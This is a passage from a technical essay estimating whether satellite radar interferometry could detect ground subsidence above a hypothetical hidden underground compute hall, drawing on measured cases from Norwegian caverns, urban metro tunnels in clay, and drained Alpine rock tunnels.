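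The surface sinks by less than this because solid rock around the site holds up part of what lies above it. For a closing layer of radius R at depth d, the dip at the centre is a fraction 1 − d³/(R² + d²)^(3/2) of the closure. A circle with the area of the site has a radius of 178 metres, so the fraction is 58 per cent and the dip is 2.7 millimetres. The missing weight, now spread over the whole site, lifts the centre by 0.8 millimetres, leaving it about 1.9 millimetres lower than before.

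This is the more realistic of the two estimates. Spread over three years of digging, the movement is about 0.6 millimetres a year. Along Sentinel-1's line of sight, the total is about 1.5 millimetres, or a phase change of 20 degrees. This is well below the error that weather can cause in a single pair of images.

### A large cavern that engineers measured

Calculations like these can leave out something important, so a measured case is better evidence. The best comparison is the ice hockey hall at Gjøvik in Norway, which crews dug between 1991 and 1993 for the Winter Olympics. Olsson and Nilsen describe it as the largest rock cavern for public use in the world. It is 61 metres wide, 95 metres long and 25 metres high, with a volume of 140,000 cubic metres. Only 25 to 55 metres of jointed gneiss lie above it.

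The engineers placed extensometers in seven holes drilled down from the surface and three drilled up from the roof. These instruments measure the change in distance between two points along a borehole. The central extensometer recorded less than 4 millimetres. Extensometers cannot detect movement that the surface and the roof share, so surveyors also measured the height of the ground above the hall by levelling. Adding the extensometer readings from the surface and roof holes to the levelling results gave a maximum displacement of about 7 millimetres, within the 5 to 10 millimetres that computer models had predicted for the roof. The movement slowed after the crew had excavated the hall to its full width and stopped after about 300 days.

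Most of those 7 millimetres of movement occurred between the roof and the surface. Subtracting the central extensometer's reading leaves roughly 3 millimetres to divide between the roof instruments and the surface. The ground above the cavern, one of the widest in the world, therefore sank by a few millimetres at most.

Gjøvik is a fairer comparison with the example hall than its smaller size suggests, because in the sphere model both the dip and the lift are proportional to volume divided by depth. Gjøvik has a little over a quarter of the hall's volume at about a quarter of its depth, so the two ratios are nearly equal. The formulas do not strictly apply to a cavern so large for its depth, but the movement measured at Gjøvik is of the same order as the estimate for the example hall.

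Still, Gjøvik is a single site, and its builders tested the rock before they committed to building. They found a horizontal pressure of 3 to 5 megapascals, several times the pressure from the rock above. This pressure clamps the blocks of the roof together, and Olsson and Nilsen consider it necessary to keep so wide a span stable. The builders of a hidden hall could run the same tests and reject sites that failed them.

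### What would make the movement larger

Joints in the rock matter most, because they close more easily than the solid rock between them compresses. A heavily jointed mass can therefore be several times softer than a laboratory sample. If E is 5 gigapascals instead of 30, every elastic movement is six times as large.

| Vertical movement at the centre | E = 30 GPa | E = 5 GPa |
|---|---|---|
| Sphere: closure | 1.0 mm down | 5.9 mm down |
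| Sphere: missing weight | 1.1 mm up | 6.6 mm up |
| Sphere: sum | 0.1 mm up | 0.7 mm up |
| Shortening of the pillars alone | 1.8 mm | 10.6 mm |
| Parallel caverns: surface, all effects | 1.9 mm down | 11 mm down |

In the softer rock, parallel caverns would cause about as much subsidence as Livermore described. The case for an undetectable hall therefore depends on strong rock as well as depth.

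Some Norwegian tunnels cross much worse rock than that at Gjøvik. The Norwegian Tunnelling Society's *Publication No. 14* (2020) reports computer models of a weak zone in the Frøya tunnel near Trondheim. The zone had a rating of 0.0013 on the Q scale, which engineers use to grade rock, compared with an average of 12 at Gjøvik. The models gave maximum displacements of 14 to 17 millimetres at the tunnel, depending on the type of support, and the surface would move less. In another Norwegian tunnel, through shale and siltstone, the rock was still moving by about 1 millimetre a month almost six months after the crew had installed the supports. The builders of a hall can drill test holes and choose another part of the mountain, whereas a road tunnel has to cross whatever rock lies on its route.

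In sound rock, moving the example hall up to a depth of 100 metres would halve the load on its pillars and reduce the second estimate to about 1 millimetre. However, rock near the surface is usually more broken, which could increase the movement. At the Gotthard pass, Zangerl and colleagues estimate that the largest unbroken blocks are about 10 metres across at the level of the highway tunnel but only 3 metres across at the surface.

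Wider caverns and thinner pillars would increase the movement even in good rock. With caverns and pillars 60 metres wide, the surface would sink by roughly 5 millimetres. If pillars took up a quarter of the site instead of half, the extra load on them would triple, and they would shorten by 5.3 millimetres instead of 1.8. Miners often accept thin pillars because ore left in them earns nothing, but the owner of a compute hall loses little by leaving more rock in place.

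A roof failure could invalidate the elastic calculation, but the collapse might still not reach the surface. Broken rock takes up more room than solid rock. If it expands by 30 per cent, an assumed but ordinary figure, a collapse spreading straight up from a 10-metre-high cavern would fill the space with rubble after about 33 metres. More than 150 metres of rock would remain above it. The loosened ground could sag more than the elastic estimates predict, but the owner of a hall full of expensive computers would have a strong reason to bolt the roof and prevent a collapse.

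### Water and heat

All these estimates assume that the rock is dry and its temperature constant, and either assumption could be wrong. Above the Gotthard highway tunnel, surveyors found up to 12 centimetres of subsidence in the kind of rock where engineers had expected none, and Zangerl and colleagues attribute it to water draining into the tunnel. That is about 60 times the elastic estimate of 2 millimetres for the example hall. Heat from 150 megawatts of computers could instead raise the ground if some of it escaped into the rock. To limit the movement to 2 millimetres, builders would therefore have to keep groundwater out of the caverns, and operators would have to carry the heat away.

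## Tunnels and metro lines in soft ground

The best evidence that satellites can detect underground construction comes from cities built on clay, silt and sand. Engineers use a short formula to predict how much a tunnel will lower the ground there. According to the formula, two tunnels of the same size and depth can lower the surface by very different amounts, depending on the soil and how carefully the crew works.

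### The trough formula

In cross-section, the dip above a tunnel in soft ground looks like a bell curve turned upside down. At a horizontal distance y from the tunnel's centre line, the ground sinks by

S(y) = S_max × e^(−y² / 2i²)

Here S_max is the settlement directly above the tunnel, and i is the distance from the centre line to the steepest part of the trough. At 3i from the centre line, the ground hardly sinks.

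The area of this curve is √(2π) × i × S_max, or about 2.5 × i × S_max. If the soil above the tunnel keeps its volume as it sinks, that area equals the ground lost into each metre of tunnel, which is the volume loss multiplied by the tunnel's cross-section. This gives

maximum settlement = volume loss × cross-section / (2.5 × i)

In clay, the width parameter of the settlement trough, i, is about half the depth of the tunnel's centre. Crossrail's *Volume loss long term settlement Kempton Court Whitechapel* uses that ratio to predict short-term settlement over its station tunnels in London Clay.

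The tunnel at Willington Quay, from which Happer and colleagues took their figures, is 4.25 metres wide, and its centre is 13.4 metres deep. Its cross-section is therefore 14.2 square metres, and i is 6.7 metres. The ground had sunk by 2.2 centimetres after 23 days, which implies a volume loss of

0.022 × 2.5 × 6.7 / 14.2 = 2.6 per cent

After 504 days the ground had sunk by 8 centimetres, which implies a volume loss of 9.4 per cent. That is close to the 10 per cent that the JASON group considered typical of pipeline tunnels, but most of the lost volume was not soil that had moved into the tunnel.

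### An unusual tunnel

The original measurements are in Glossop's (1978) doctoral thesis from Durham University, *Soil deformations caused by soft-ground tunnelling*, which describes a crew digging a sewer tunnel by hand inside a steel shield, through very soft silty clay about 11 metres below the water table. In laboratory tests, samples of this clay squeezed out of a hole at 9 to 65 millimetres a minute at the pressure of the overlying ground. The crew kept the tunnel full of compressed air to hold back the clay and water.

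The settlement in the first 23 days came mostly from clay moving into the tunnel. After the contractor released the air pressure, water drained out of the surrounding clay, which then compressed, a process called consolidation. The settlement grew to 81 millimetres and stopped about 450 days after it began. The trough also became wider, with its steepest part 9 metres from the centre line.

Glossop measured two other tunnels for the same sewerage scheme. At Howdon, a crew dug a tunnel 3.7 metres wide and 14.2 metres deep without a shield, because the stony clay there was about ten times as strong. The surface sank by 11 millimetres, a volume loss of just under 2 per cent. At Hebburn, in firm layered clay, it sank by 7.9 millimetres. The Willington Quay trough, which Happer and colleagues called a typical example, was seven to ten times as deep as the troughs at Howdon and Hebburn.

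Modern machines lose less ground because they press against the soil in front of them as they dig. According to Tunnels and Tunnelling's *Tunnelling induced settlements in London Clay*, volume loss is around 1 per cent in many cases, and a well-controlled machine should reliably stay below that. Along 1.5 kilometres of tunnel for HS1, the high-speed railway to the Channel Tunnel, the loss was nearly always less than 1 per cent. Crossrail set a contractual limit of 1.25 per cent for some of its tunnels at Whitechapel.

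Had a machine of this kind dug the Willington Quay tunnel, the formula gives much less settlement.

| Willington Quay tunnel | Volume loss | Maximum settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Measured after 23 days | 2.6% (implied) | 22 mm |
| Measured after 504 days | 9.4% (implied) | 80 mm |
| Modern machine, upper figure | 1% | 8.5 mm |
| Modern machine, lower figure | 0.5% | 4.2 mm |

An analyst can detect a settlement of 4 to 8 millimetres with a long series of radar images, but the settlement trough is only about 40 metres wide. A Sentinel-1 pixel measures roughly 5 by 20 metres, so the deepest part of the trough is only a few pixels wide. However, the trough runs the whole length of the tunnel, so an analyst who knows the route can average the measurements along it.

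Depth weakens the signal further. At 200 metres, the depth of the example hall, i would be 100 metres, and the same tunnel with a 1 per cent volume loss would lower the surface by 0.6 millimetres. A hall is much larger than a sewer, but volume loss in strong rock is also far less than 1 per cent.

### Settlement after the digging stops

The JASON group expected the ground to keep sinking after construction, but whether it does depends largely on whether the tunnel leaks. A leaky lining drains the surrounding clay, which consolidates for years. Tunnels and Tunnelling reports very little long-term settlement where the lining is watertight compared with the clay.

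Long-term settlement differed widely between two tunnel sites in London. Under St James's Park, on the Jubilee line extension, parts of the tunnel lining are visibly wet. The ground there kept settling for 16 years after construction, and the total reached about five times the short-term figure. At Dagenham, in east London, the builders of the Channel Tunnel railway filled the gap behind the lining with grout. The long-term settlement there was only about equal to the short-term settlement, and most of it came quickly. The soil also differed, so the lining may not fully explain the contrast.

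Engineers do not always predict long-term settlement well. Hill and Stärk (2016), in *Long-term settlement following SCL-tunnel excavation*, report that the ground over Crossrail's sprayed-concrete-lined tunnels at Whitechapel and Liverpool Street did not stabilise soon after the digging had passed, and that the settlement trough became significantly deeper and wider. At the start of the project, engineers had expected long-term settlement to be marginal.

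Images taken after construction would therefore help reveal a hidden site in clay mainly if the builders had waterproofed it poorly.

### Movement from the tunnels themselves

The broadest radar survey of metro lines covers 67 of them in and around Guangzhou, Shenzhen, Hong Kong and Macao, including 25 lines or sections under construction. *Megalopolitan-scale ground deformation along metro lines in the Guangdong-Hong Kong-Macao Greater Bay* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2023) uses Sentinel-1 images from March 2017 to February 2022 to measure about 1.6 million points within 300 metres of the lines. Their movement ranged from 39.4 millimetres a year away from the satellite (sinking) to 14.2 millimetres a year towards it (rising).

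These extremes are rare, as all but 0.11 per cent of the measured rates were within 12 millimetres a year. In most areas the ground moved by less than 5 millimetres a year. Because the survey covered every line in the region, it gives a fairer picture than a study of one damaged street. Many of the lines were already open, so the figures are not only for ground above active digging.

Where crews were digging, the cause was often clear from the timing. Along Line 1 in Dongguan, the ground sank slowly until the middle of 2020, then rapidly from September. The worst point had dropped 86 millimetres by the end of the survey. In some other places, the sinking stopped when the excavation did.

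In Foshan, the ground sank most, by a total of 187 millimetres, near the spot where a metro tunnel collapsed during construction in February 2018. Zhang and colleagues associate the movement with leaking groundwater and the consolidation of soft soil. Sentinel-1 images showed total subsidence of about 200 millimetres at a shield-driven tunnel and its access shafts in South Korea, and researchers compared this result with levelling on the ground. Pumping out groundwater had lowered the water table there, and the soft soil layers compressed.

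The trough formula suggests that ground loss alone cannot explain such totals. A metro tunnel 6.3 metres wide and 15 metres deep, assumed but ordinary dimensions, would have to lose ground equal to 11 per cent of its volume to lower the surface by 187 millimetres. That is more than ten times the loss from a well-run tunnelling machine. The most conspicuous signals over city tunnels therefore come mainly from groundwater loss or accidents.

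### Movement from station pits and new buildings

Metro builders usually dig stations, shafts and tunnel entrances as open pits, and these often move the ground more than the tunnels between them. For a road tunnel under an estuary at Sanya, on China's southern coast, crews froze the ground to dig beneath the water but dug open pits on both banks. *Joint PS–SBAS Time-Series InSAR for Sustainable Urban Infrastructure Management* (2026) reports that most of the route moved by less than 5 millimetres a year, while one point in a 330-metre open-pit section sank by 75.7 millimetres in three years.

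That section lies on soft marine clay, and it sank faster after May 2023, during key stages of construction. The researchers concluded that the main cause was pumping to keep the pit dry. They also found that the ground sank faster one or two months after heavy rain. Without continuous groundwater measurements, they could not calculate how much each cause contributed.

Other cities fit this pattern. *Preliminary risk assessment of metro lines subjected to adjacent disturbance* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined places along the metro in Changsha, China, where settlement differed by more than 20 millimetres. Satellite photographs showed that building pits had influenced most of them. *Evaluating Metro Construction Impacts on Urban Ground Stability Using Multi-Temporal Sentinel-1 InSAR* (Coskun, Bayik and colleagues) studied a new 15-kilometre line in Gebze, near Istanbul, and found that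 the ground moved fastest around one station, by up to about 13.5 millimetres a year. Points at several stations dropped sharply just before 2021. Simultaneous work there might explain this, but so might an error across the whole map, and there were no ground measurements to check against.

Digging a pit can also make the ground rise. At Gangxia North, an interchange in Shenzhen, one point sank by 11 millimetres between March and June 2019 while crews were building the pit's walls. Over the next two years it rose by up to 16 millimetres. Zhang and colleagues think that pumping may have caused the sinking and that removing soil from the pit contributed to the rise. The estimates for the example hall include the same kind of rebound.

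The weight of new buildings and the digging of their foundation pits also move the ground. Macao's light railway runs almost entirely on viaducts, yet ground beside it sank at up to 37 millimetres a year. The total reached 185 millimetres, almost the same as near the collapsed tunnel in Foshan. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to nearby construction and the geology of the area, much of which is land reclaimed from the sea. In Hong Kong, where nearly all the lines had been open for years, some points still sank at 16 millimetres a year because of other building work.

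A map of sinking rates alone is not enough to distinguish the Macao building sites from the Foshan tunnel. Zhang and colleagues told the causes apart by checking what was being built at each place and when, and by visiting some of the sites.

### How well the measurements agree with the ground

Few of these studies could check their results thoroughly. Hong Kong and Macao have 29 permanent GPS stations, but only two were close enough to a metro line and had long enough records to compare with the radar. The two methods typically differed by 3.3 millimetres, which is small compared with the 86 millimetres in Dongguan but not compared with the 4 to 8 millimetres expected over a well-dug tunnel.

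In *Surface Displacement Monitoring for Urban Underground Transportation Infrastructure Construction*, Kim, Hwang and Park (2026) studied ground movement around a new underground road in Busan, South Korea. They chose 68 control points well away from the road and assumed that these were stable. Most stayed within 10 millimetres of their starting position, but three groups varied by up to 20 millimetres. Kim and colleagues suggest that the excavation might have affected those groups. They also report subsidence of up to 20 millimetres near a road junction and along both banks of a river. This is no larger than the variation at the control points, so it is weak evidence that the tunnel moved the ground.

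Two radar methods measured very different ground movement over the same tunnel in Shenzhen. Mo, Zhang and colleagues studied a hotel and the surrounding streets above the route of Line 16 in *Tunneling-induced Ground Subsidence Revealed by Spaceborne and UAV-borne Synthetic Aperture Radar Interferometry*. Satellite radar from Sentinel-1 measured sinking of 2 to 7 millimetres a year, while radar on a drone measured movements between 2.7 centimetres of sinking and 1 centimetre of uplift.

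Mo and colleagues suggest that the drone may have recorded a brief movement, such as sinking that reversed when workers injected grout. But the two drone images behind that result were taken less than two minutes apart, and a drop of more than 2 centimetres in that time would have alarmed people on the street. A more likely cause is the drone's uneven flight path, which Mo and colleagues also list as a source of error. Satellite navigation fixed the drone's position precisely for less than half of the flight.

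A section of road in the study area, about 3 metres by 2, collapsed 31 days after the flight. Mo and colleagues treat the collapse and the damage they saw on nearby buildings as support for their method. The collapse confirms that the ground was unstable, but not that it had moved by the amount the drone recorded.

Satellites with finer resolution may do better on small targets. In Copenhagen, Petrella, an engineer at the consultancy Arup, compared images from the X-band satellites TerraSAR-X and COSMO-SkyMed with three-dimensional survey measurements around a metro station where piling and excavation had moved the ground. He combined views from both directions with assumptions about how soil moves around a deep pit to recover the sideways movement as well as the sinking.

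In 2017, before tunnelling began under Melbourne's city centre, Garthwaite and colleagues (2026) tested the method there with eight months of COSMO-SkyMed images from both directions. According to Coskun and colleagues, they compared the results with levelling. The trial recorded how the ground behaved before tunnelling, but it could not show whether the method would detect the tunnels.

| Study | Sentinel-1 images | Check on the ground | Largest sinking reported |
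|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 67 lines | 292, from 146 dates, 2017–2022 | Two GPS stations | 39 mm a year |
| *Joint PS–SBAS Time-Series InSAR for Sustainable Urban Infrastructure Management*, Sanya | 65, 2022–2025 | No levelling or GPS | 76 mm in total |
| Coskun and colleagues, Gebze | 213, 2019–2025 | None | About 13.5 mm a year |
| Mo and colleagues, Shenzhen | 28, 2024–2025 | Site visit, drone radar | 7 mm a year |

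### Seattle, where the ground sank and rose again

Pumping groundwater can move the ground over a far larger area than a tunnel does, and some of the movement reverses when the pumps stop. Both happened in Seattle after a tunnelling machine 17.5 metres in diameter broke down. To repair the machine, engineers dug a shaft 37 metres deep and installed 15 wells in and around it to keep it dry. The wells began pumping in October 2014. The four deepest, at 61 metres, drew at least 3,500 cubic metres of water a day.

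By the end of December, draining the ground around a single repair shaft had caused an area of 0.4 square kilometres to sink, by more than 2.5 centimetres at the deepest point. If the dip was roughly a cone, its volume was about 3,300 cubic metres, compared with 2,600 cubic metres for Livermore's hypothetical dip over an underground facility.

Wnuk, Zhou and Gutierrez, in *Tunneling- and dewatering-induced rapid differential ground rebound and delayed subsidence*, tracked the subsequent ground movement with 275 Sentinel-1 images from three viewing tracks, taken between November 2014 and October 2019. Engineers shut off the last wells within three days in January 2016. As the groundwater returned, the soil swelled, and by August one point had risen by nearly 3 centimetres. From late January to mid-March it rose at a rate of 17 centimetres a year. The results broadly agreed with measurements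 from a GPS station in the area and with earlier ones from the Canadian satellite RADARSAT-2.

The rise was very uneven. One point that had sunk by more than 3 centimetres hardly rose, and in some places the movement differed by more than 2 centimetres over less than 100 metres. Wnuk and colleagues attribute this to the mixture of soils under the city. Sand and gravel expand again when water refills them, but clay that has lost its water stays largely compressed.

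Meanwhile, a wider area of about 20 square kilometres sank by up to 3 centimetres. In a deep well about 850 metres from the shaft, the water level fell by more than 7 metres within two months of the start of deep pumping. The ground there began to sink only after five months, and it dropped by 2.4 centimetres over the following four years. Parts of the wider area were still sinking three years after the pumps had stopped, because water drains slowly from fine-grained soil.

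Such a delay would mislead someone trying to date a secret excavation. An analyst who saw only the ground around that well would put the start of pumping five months too late and might conclude that it was still going on years after it had ended. The extent of the dip would also be a poor guide to the size of the shaft, because it depended on the soil and the pumping instead.

Uplift is more informative about the cause. A tunnel squeezed by soil does not widen again, so ground that sinks and then quickly rises suggests that someone lowered the groundwater and let it recover. The rise above parts of the Los Angeles metro may have had a similar cause. But an open pit can also produce uplift, as at Gangxia North, and an analyst would need photographs of the site to rule out a pit.

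### What a city provides that a hidden site may not

All these measurements depend on stable reflectors. Macdonald, Iannacone and colleagues, who describe three tunnel projects, put the density of radar points in cities at tens of thousands per square kilometre. At 10,000 per square kilometre, about 1,000 points would lie above the example hall. Zhang and colleagues found far fewer points where metro lines ran past forested hills, and few where construction was extensive. Building work destroys stable surfaces, so much of the ground directly above a dig can be missing from the map.

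The researchers also knew where to look. Zhang and colleagues drew a strip around each metro line and processed only the points inside it. Even within the strips, they classed 205 square kilometres, about 16 per cent of the total, as at some degree of risk because of unusual movement. Someone searching the same region without a map of its tunnels would have to explain the movement in all of that area, as well as any outside the strips. Macdonald and colleagues also found unexpected movement in places that were not next to the excavation.

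Soft soil is the hardest of these advantages to replace. Soft clay squeezes into a tunnel and compresses when it loses water, and the largest movements in these cities required at least one of those processes. Busan is the closest match to the example hall, because much of the road passes through hard rock (andesite and granodiorite). But the subsidence that Kim and colleagues single out is at a junction and along river banks, and the low-lying parts of the city rest on river sediment. Busan therefore provides little evidence of movement over hard rock.

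## Rock tunnels that lower the groundwater

Surveyors discovered by accident that the ground above the Gotthard road tunnel had sunk by up to 12 centimetres. In 1998 the Swiss Federal Office of Topography completed a routine levelling survey of the road over the Gotthard Pass and found that 10 kilometres of it had sunk since the previous survey in 1970. Crews had dug the tunnel between the two surveys, through granite and gneiss several hundred metres below the road.

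Zangerl and colleagues rejected other explanations. A landslide would have moved a much shorter stretch of road and left visible traces. Surveys from 1918 and 1970 showed only the slow rise of the Alps, about 1 millimetre a year. Most of the survey marks sat on bare rock or on concrete attached to it, so settling soil could not explain the change. The standard deviation at the lowest point was under 5 millimetres. A less precise survey combining triangulation with satellite positioning confirmed the dip and showed that it reached no more than 2 kilometres to either side of the tunnel.

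Rock closing in on the tunnel could not have caused such a dip. Approximated as a stretched cone 10 kilometres long, 4 kilometres wide and 12 centimetres deep, the dip has a volume of about 1.3 million cubic metres, but the crews had removed only about 0.9 million cubic metres of rock from 10 kilometres of tunnel.

The road had sunk most near a band of granitic gneiss where the tunnellers had hit a lot of water. One 100-metre stretch of tunnel, which crosses two fault zones, let in about 300 litres a second at first and now lets in 8.

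Swiss engineers had seen water cause similar movement at Zeuzier, in the western Alps. In 1978 a concrete dam there began to bend while a crew was digging an exploratory tunnel 1.5 kilometres away. According to *Gotthard Base Tunnel* (2024), a case history from the international society of geotechnical engineers (ISSMGE), up to 1,000 litres a second poured into the tunnel. The dam sank by 13 centimetres, and the movement took six to eight years to die away. But the rock at Zeuzier is limestone and marl, and Lützenkirchen recalls in *Der Gotthard-Basistunnel bringt Bewegung ins Gebirge!* that it was unclear whether the same could happen in hard granite.

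### How drained rock sinks

Below the water table, water fills the connected cracks in rock and presses on their walls. The pressure increases by about 1 megapascal for every 100 metres of depth. It helps hold the cracks open, so the water carries part of the weight of the rock above.

When a tunnel cuts through a wet crack, the water drains out and the water pressure near the tunnel falls almost to air pressure. The rock overhead weighs as much as before, so the solid rock now carries the share of the load that the water used to carry. The cracks close slightly, and the blocks between them shorten. This compression is tiny in any one place but adds up through thick rock. At the worst point on the Gotthard road, each 100 metres of rock shortened by only 15 millimetres, but the compressed rock was about 800 metres thick, so the total was about 120 millimetres.

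The loss of pressure travels quickly along faults and slowly into the blocks between them. Zangerl and colleagues estimate that it took between 8 hours and 165 days to travel the 800 metres up a fault zone from the tunnel to the surface. Since the time grows with the square of the distance, it would take between half an hour and ten days to travel the 200 metres above the example hall in the same rock. Inside the unbroken blocks, the pressure takes from a few hours to about eight years to fall, depending on their size and how permeable the rock is. Ground above a hall could therefore begin to sink within days of the crew hitting a wet fault, and go on sinking for years.

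Most of the faults at Gotthard are nearly vertical, which makes the amount of sinking harder to explain. A flat-lying crack lowers the ground directly when it closes, but a vertical one closes sideways, so the surface sinks only because the blocks beside it spread into the gap and become slightly shorter. Zangerl and colleagues built two computer models, one of the fractures and one of the blocks. With the most reasonable inputs, the fractures accounted for 4 to 5 centimetres of sinking and the blocks for another 5 to 6. The sum is close to the measured 12 centimetres, though it is only a rough guide because the two processes affect each other. Permanent slip along the faults may have caused some of the rest.

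The results also depended on properties that nobody had measured at the site. Assuming unusually soft fractures raised the fracture model's figure to 8 centimetres, and assuming a greater supply of water from the surface lowered it to about 3. No one had recorded the water pressure in the rock before or during the digging, because no one had expected the surface to move.

The mountain sank by 12 centimetres, but its springs gave little warning, and perhaps none dried up. In 2000 springs still emerged at 2,200 to 2,300 metres above sea level near where the two wet faults should reach the surface, which suggests that the water table had not fallen far. Much of the water now entering the tunnel there is old and rises from below.

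### An estimate for the example hall

The simplest estimate treats the drained rock as a block under extra load:

settlement = pressure drop × thickness / stiffness

Suppose that the water table above the example hall lies at the surface and that the caverns drain all the rock over them. Before the digging, the water pressure rose from zero at the surface to 2 megapascals at the hall. The average drop is therefore 1 megapascal, which corresponds to a drawdown of 100 metres, over 200 metres of rock. With the stiffness of 30 gigapascals assumed earlier,

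settlement = 1 megapascal × 200 metres / 30 gigapascals ≈ 7 millimetres

In more fractured rock, with a stiffness of 10 gigapascals, full drainage would cause 20 millimetres of settlement. Digging the caverns causes about 2 millimetres of elastic movement at the higher stiffness and 6 at the lower, so full drainage would add more than three times as much.

Zangerl and colleagues use a fuller version of this formula, which gives less settlement. It accounts for the fact that the layer cannot spread sideways, which makes the layer about a fifth stiffer. It also includes Biot's coefficient, the fraction of a pressure change that is transferred to the rock's solid framework. They use a coefficient of 0.45, from measurements on unbroken granite. With both changes, the example hall's settlement falls to 2.5 millimetres at 30 gigapascals and 7.5 at 10. Open fractures transmit nearly all of the pressure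 change, however, so the settlement of a real rock mass should be between the results of the two formulas.

Comparing the example hall with the Gotthard road gives an estimate that doesn't require choosing a stiffness. Zangerl and colleagues considered it realistic to explain the 12 centimetres of sinking there by an average pressure drop of 2.5 megapascals over 1,000 metres of rock. The example hall has two fifths of that pressure drop and a fifth of that thickness, so in similar rock the ground above it would sink by 8 per cent of 12 centimetres, or about 10 millimetres.

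The surface can sink further over a deeper hall. At 400 metres, full drainage would double both the average pressure drop and the thickness of drained rock, so the surface would sink four times as far. The estimate leaves out the rock beneath the hall, which also loses some pressure. But the figures of 7 and 20 millimetres assume that the hall drains all the rock above it, and few excavations do.

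### A Swiss tunnel at the depth of the hall

Radar satellites have recorded this kind of sinking over a headrace tunnel in the Swiss Alps, which carries water to a hydropower station. The tunnel runs through metamorphic rock at an elevation of more than 2,000 metres and drained rock at depths of about 200 to 400 metres. In *Surface subsidence and uplift above a headrace tunnel in metamorphic basement rocks*, Strozzi, Delaloye and colleagues (2011) found two separate dips in the ground above it.

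One dip was a trough that followed the line of the tunnel. It deepened by about 4 centimetres along the line of sight between August 1995 and August 1996. The ascending and descending images gave similar values, so the ground had moved almost straight down. The other dip was a round cone, which also reached about 4 centimetres at its centre between 1995 and 1997. There the ascending and descending values differed, so the ground had also moved sideways.

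Between 1997 and 1999, after workers had lined the tunnel with permeable concrete segments, the ground at both places rose by about 1 centimetre. Instruments in deep wells nearby recorded a fall in water pressure and then a partial recovery. The explanation is therefore better supported than at the Gotthard road tunnel, where the evidence is that the sinking coincides with the wettest part of the tunnel. About three quarters of the sinking remained after some of the water returned.

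The measured settlement of 40 millimetres can be used to test the simple formula. For full drainage and a rock stiffness of 30 gigapascals, the formula predicts 7 millimetres above a tunnel 200 metres deep and 27 millimetres above one 400 metres deep, both too small. At 10 gigapascals it predicts 20 and 80 millimetres, and the measured value lies between them. Compression below the tunnel may explain part of the gap between the measurement and the lower predictions, but the headrace tunnel measurement is still a reason to take the higher estimate for the example hall seriously.

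A long, narrow tunnel produced the round cone, presumably because water drained mainly at one spot. A drainage dip follows the cracks that carry the water, so a round dip can form where there is no hall, and a hall that drains a fault could produce a long one.

### The Gotthard Base Tunnel

The discovery on the pass road gave the builders of the Gotthard Base Tunnel, a much deeper railway tunnel under the same mountains, reason to worry. The 57-kilometre tunnel passes near three concrete dams, Nalps, Santa Maria and Curnera. Sinking ground can push the sides of a valley together or pull them apart, and a thin arch dam can tolerate only a few centimetres of either. Surveyors therefore began automatic measurements years before the crews arrived, which makes this the best place to compare radar with instruments on the ground.

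Strozzi, Caduff and colleagues (2017), in *Widespread surface subsidence measured with satellite SAR interferometry*, used images from two generations of European satellites. The ERS-1 and ERS-2 images showed no movement between 1992 and 2000. The ENVISAT images, from 2003 to 2010, showed the same villages and sparsely vegetated slopes sinking by 1 to 12 millimetres a year. The maps also included areas where nobody had taken ground measurements.

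The ground surveys found movement of a similar size. Lützenkirchen reports a maximum of almost 100 millimetres by the summer of 2015, and thinks the true maximum was slightly larger and lay near the Nalps dam. At the highest rate ENVISAT measured, the ground would sink 84 millimetres in seven years. The periods and places differ, so the comparison confirms the scale of the radar measurements but not their accuracy at individual points.

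| Dam | Long-term settlement | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Nalps | 62 ± 5 mm | Close to the tunnel |
| Santa Maria | 12 ± 3 mm | About 2.5 km to one side |
| Curnera | No significant effect | Farther away |

The settlements at Nalps and Santa Maria are long-term estimates that ISSMGE gives from a computer model corrected with measurements from 2015.

The surveys also show that the ground at Nalps began to settle when the tunnel face was still 500 to 1,000 metres away, and sank fastest only after the face had moved about a kilometre past. According to Lützenkirchen, the movement had stopped or slowed greatly in most places by 2016, about five years after excavation ended. As in Seattle, the ground kept sinking after the work that caused it was finished, but an analyst with a dense time series could still date the digging to within a year or so.

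The surveyors first had to remove a natural movement from their measurements. Hansmann, Loew and Evans, in *Reversible rock-slope deformations caused by cyclic water-table fluctuations in mountain slopes*, describe valley sides that move together by up to 16 millimetres when snowmelt raises the water table, then apart as it falls. The slopes responded to heavy summer rain within a day. Because the networks had been running for years, the researchers could predict this cycle from rainfall and snow depth and subtract it. The remaining movement was lasting, and it began at one end of the Nalps valley in the second half of 2005 and at the other end in late 2008, matching the tunnel's progress. The ERS images gave the radar study a similar record of the undisturbed ground, although snow and steep slopes leave gaps in such data.

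Even with the pass road as a warning, the experts' forecast was too low. *AlpTransit Gotthard Dam Safety Monitoring*, a page from BSF Swissphoto, the company that ran the measurements, gives an expected subsidence of up to 5 centimetres, but the ground sank by nearly twice that. A later three-dimensional model, in *Groundwater drainage-induced rock mass deformation during the Gotthard Base Tunnel excavation* (2022), reproduces the measured movement well, but the modellers had detailed site data and could compare their result with what had happened. The builders of a secret hall would have to rely on a forecast and could not consult the same range of experts.

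### Wet tunnels in Iceland and Genoa

Crews began digging the Vaðlaheiði road tunnel in northern Iceland in July 2013. The tunnel is 7.4 kilometres long and at most about 500 metres deep. In February 2014, after digging 1.9 kilometres, they struck a vein of water that poured in at about 350 litres a second. In January 2021 the tunnel was still discharging about 250 litres a second.

*Potential link between mountain subsidence and water discharge from a tunnel* examined the hill above the tunnel with Sentinel-1 images from two ascending and two descending tracks. Part of the hill sank by about 10 millimetres between the summers of 2015 and 2016, then by about 5 millimetres a year until the summer of 2020, for a total of roughly 30 millimetres. ENVISAT images from 2004 to 2010 showed no sinking there. The researchers call the link with the tunnel only possible, which is fair because the older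 images end three years before the digging began.

The ground probably sank by more than the measured 30 millimetres in total. Sentinel-1 coverage of Iceland began in the summer of 2015, more than a year after the water broke in. If the ground sank fastest at the beginning, as it did at Zeuzier, the satellites missed that phase. They still detected movement because the tunnel went on draining. If the builders had sealed the leak within a few months, Sentinel-1 might have detected nothing.

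Genoa's Fereggiano tunnel, which carries floodwater to the sea, provides less certain evidence about hard rock because soft clay and river deposits lie above parts of the marly limestone it runs through. In *Detection and Monitoring of Tunneling Induced Ground Movements Using Sentinel-1 SAR Interferometry*, Roccheggiani, Piacentini and colleagues (2019) processed 320 images from April 2015 to October 2018. The ground sank by up to 30 millimetres along the satellite's line of sight. The movement began in the south in mid-2016 and reached the northern end in late 2017, as blasting advanced north. At each point, the ground stabilised after five or six months.

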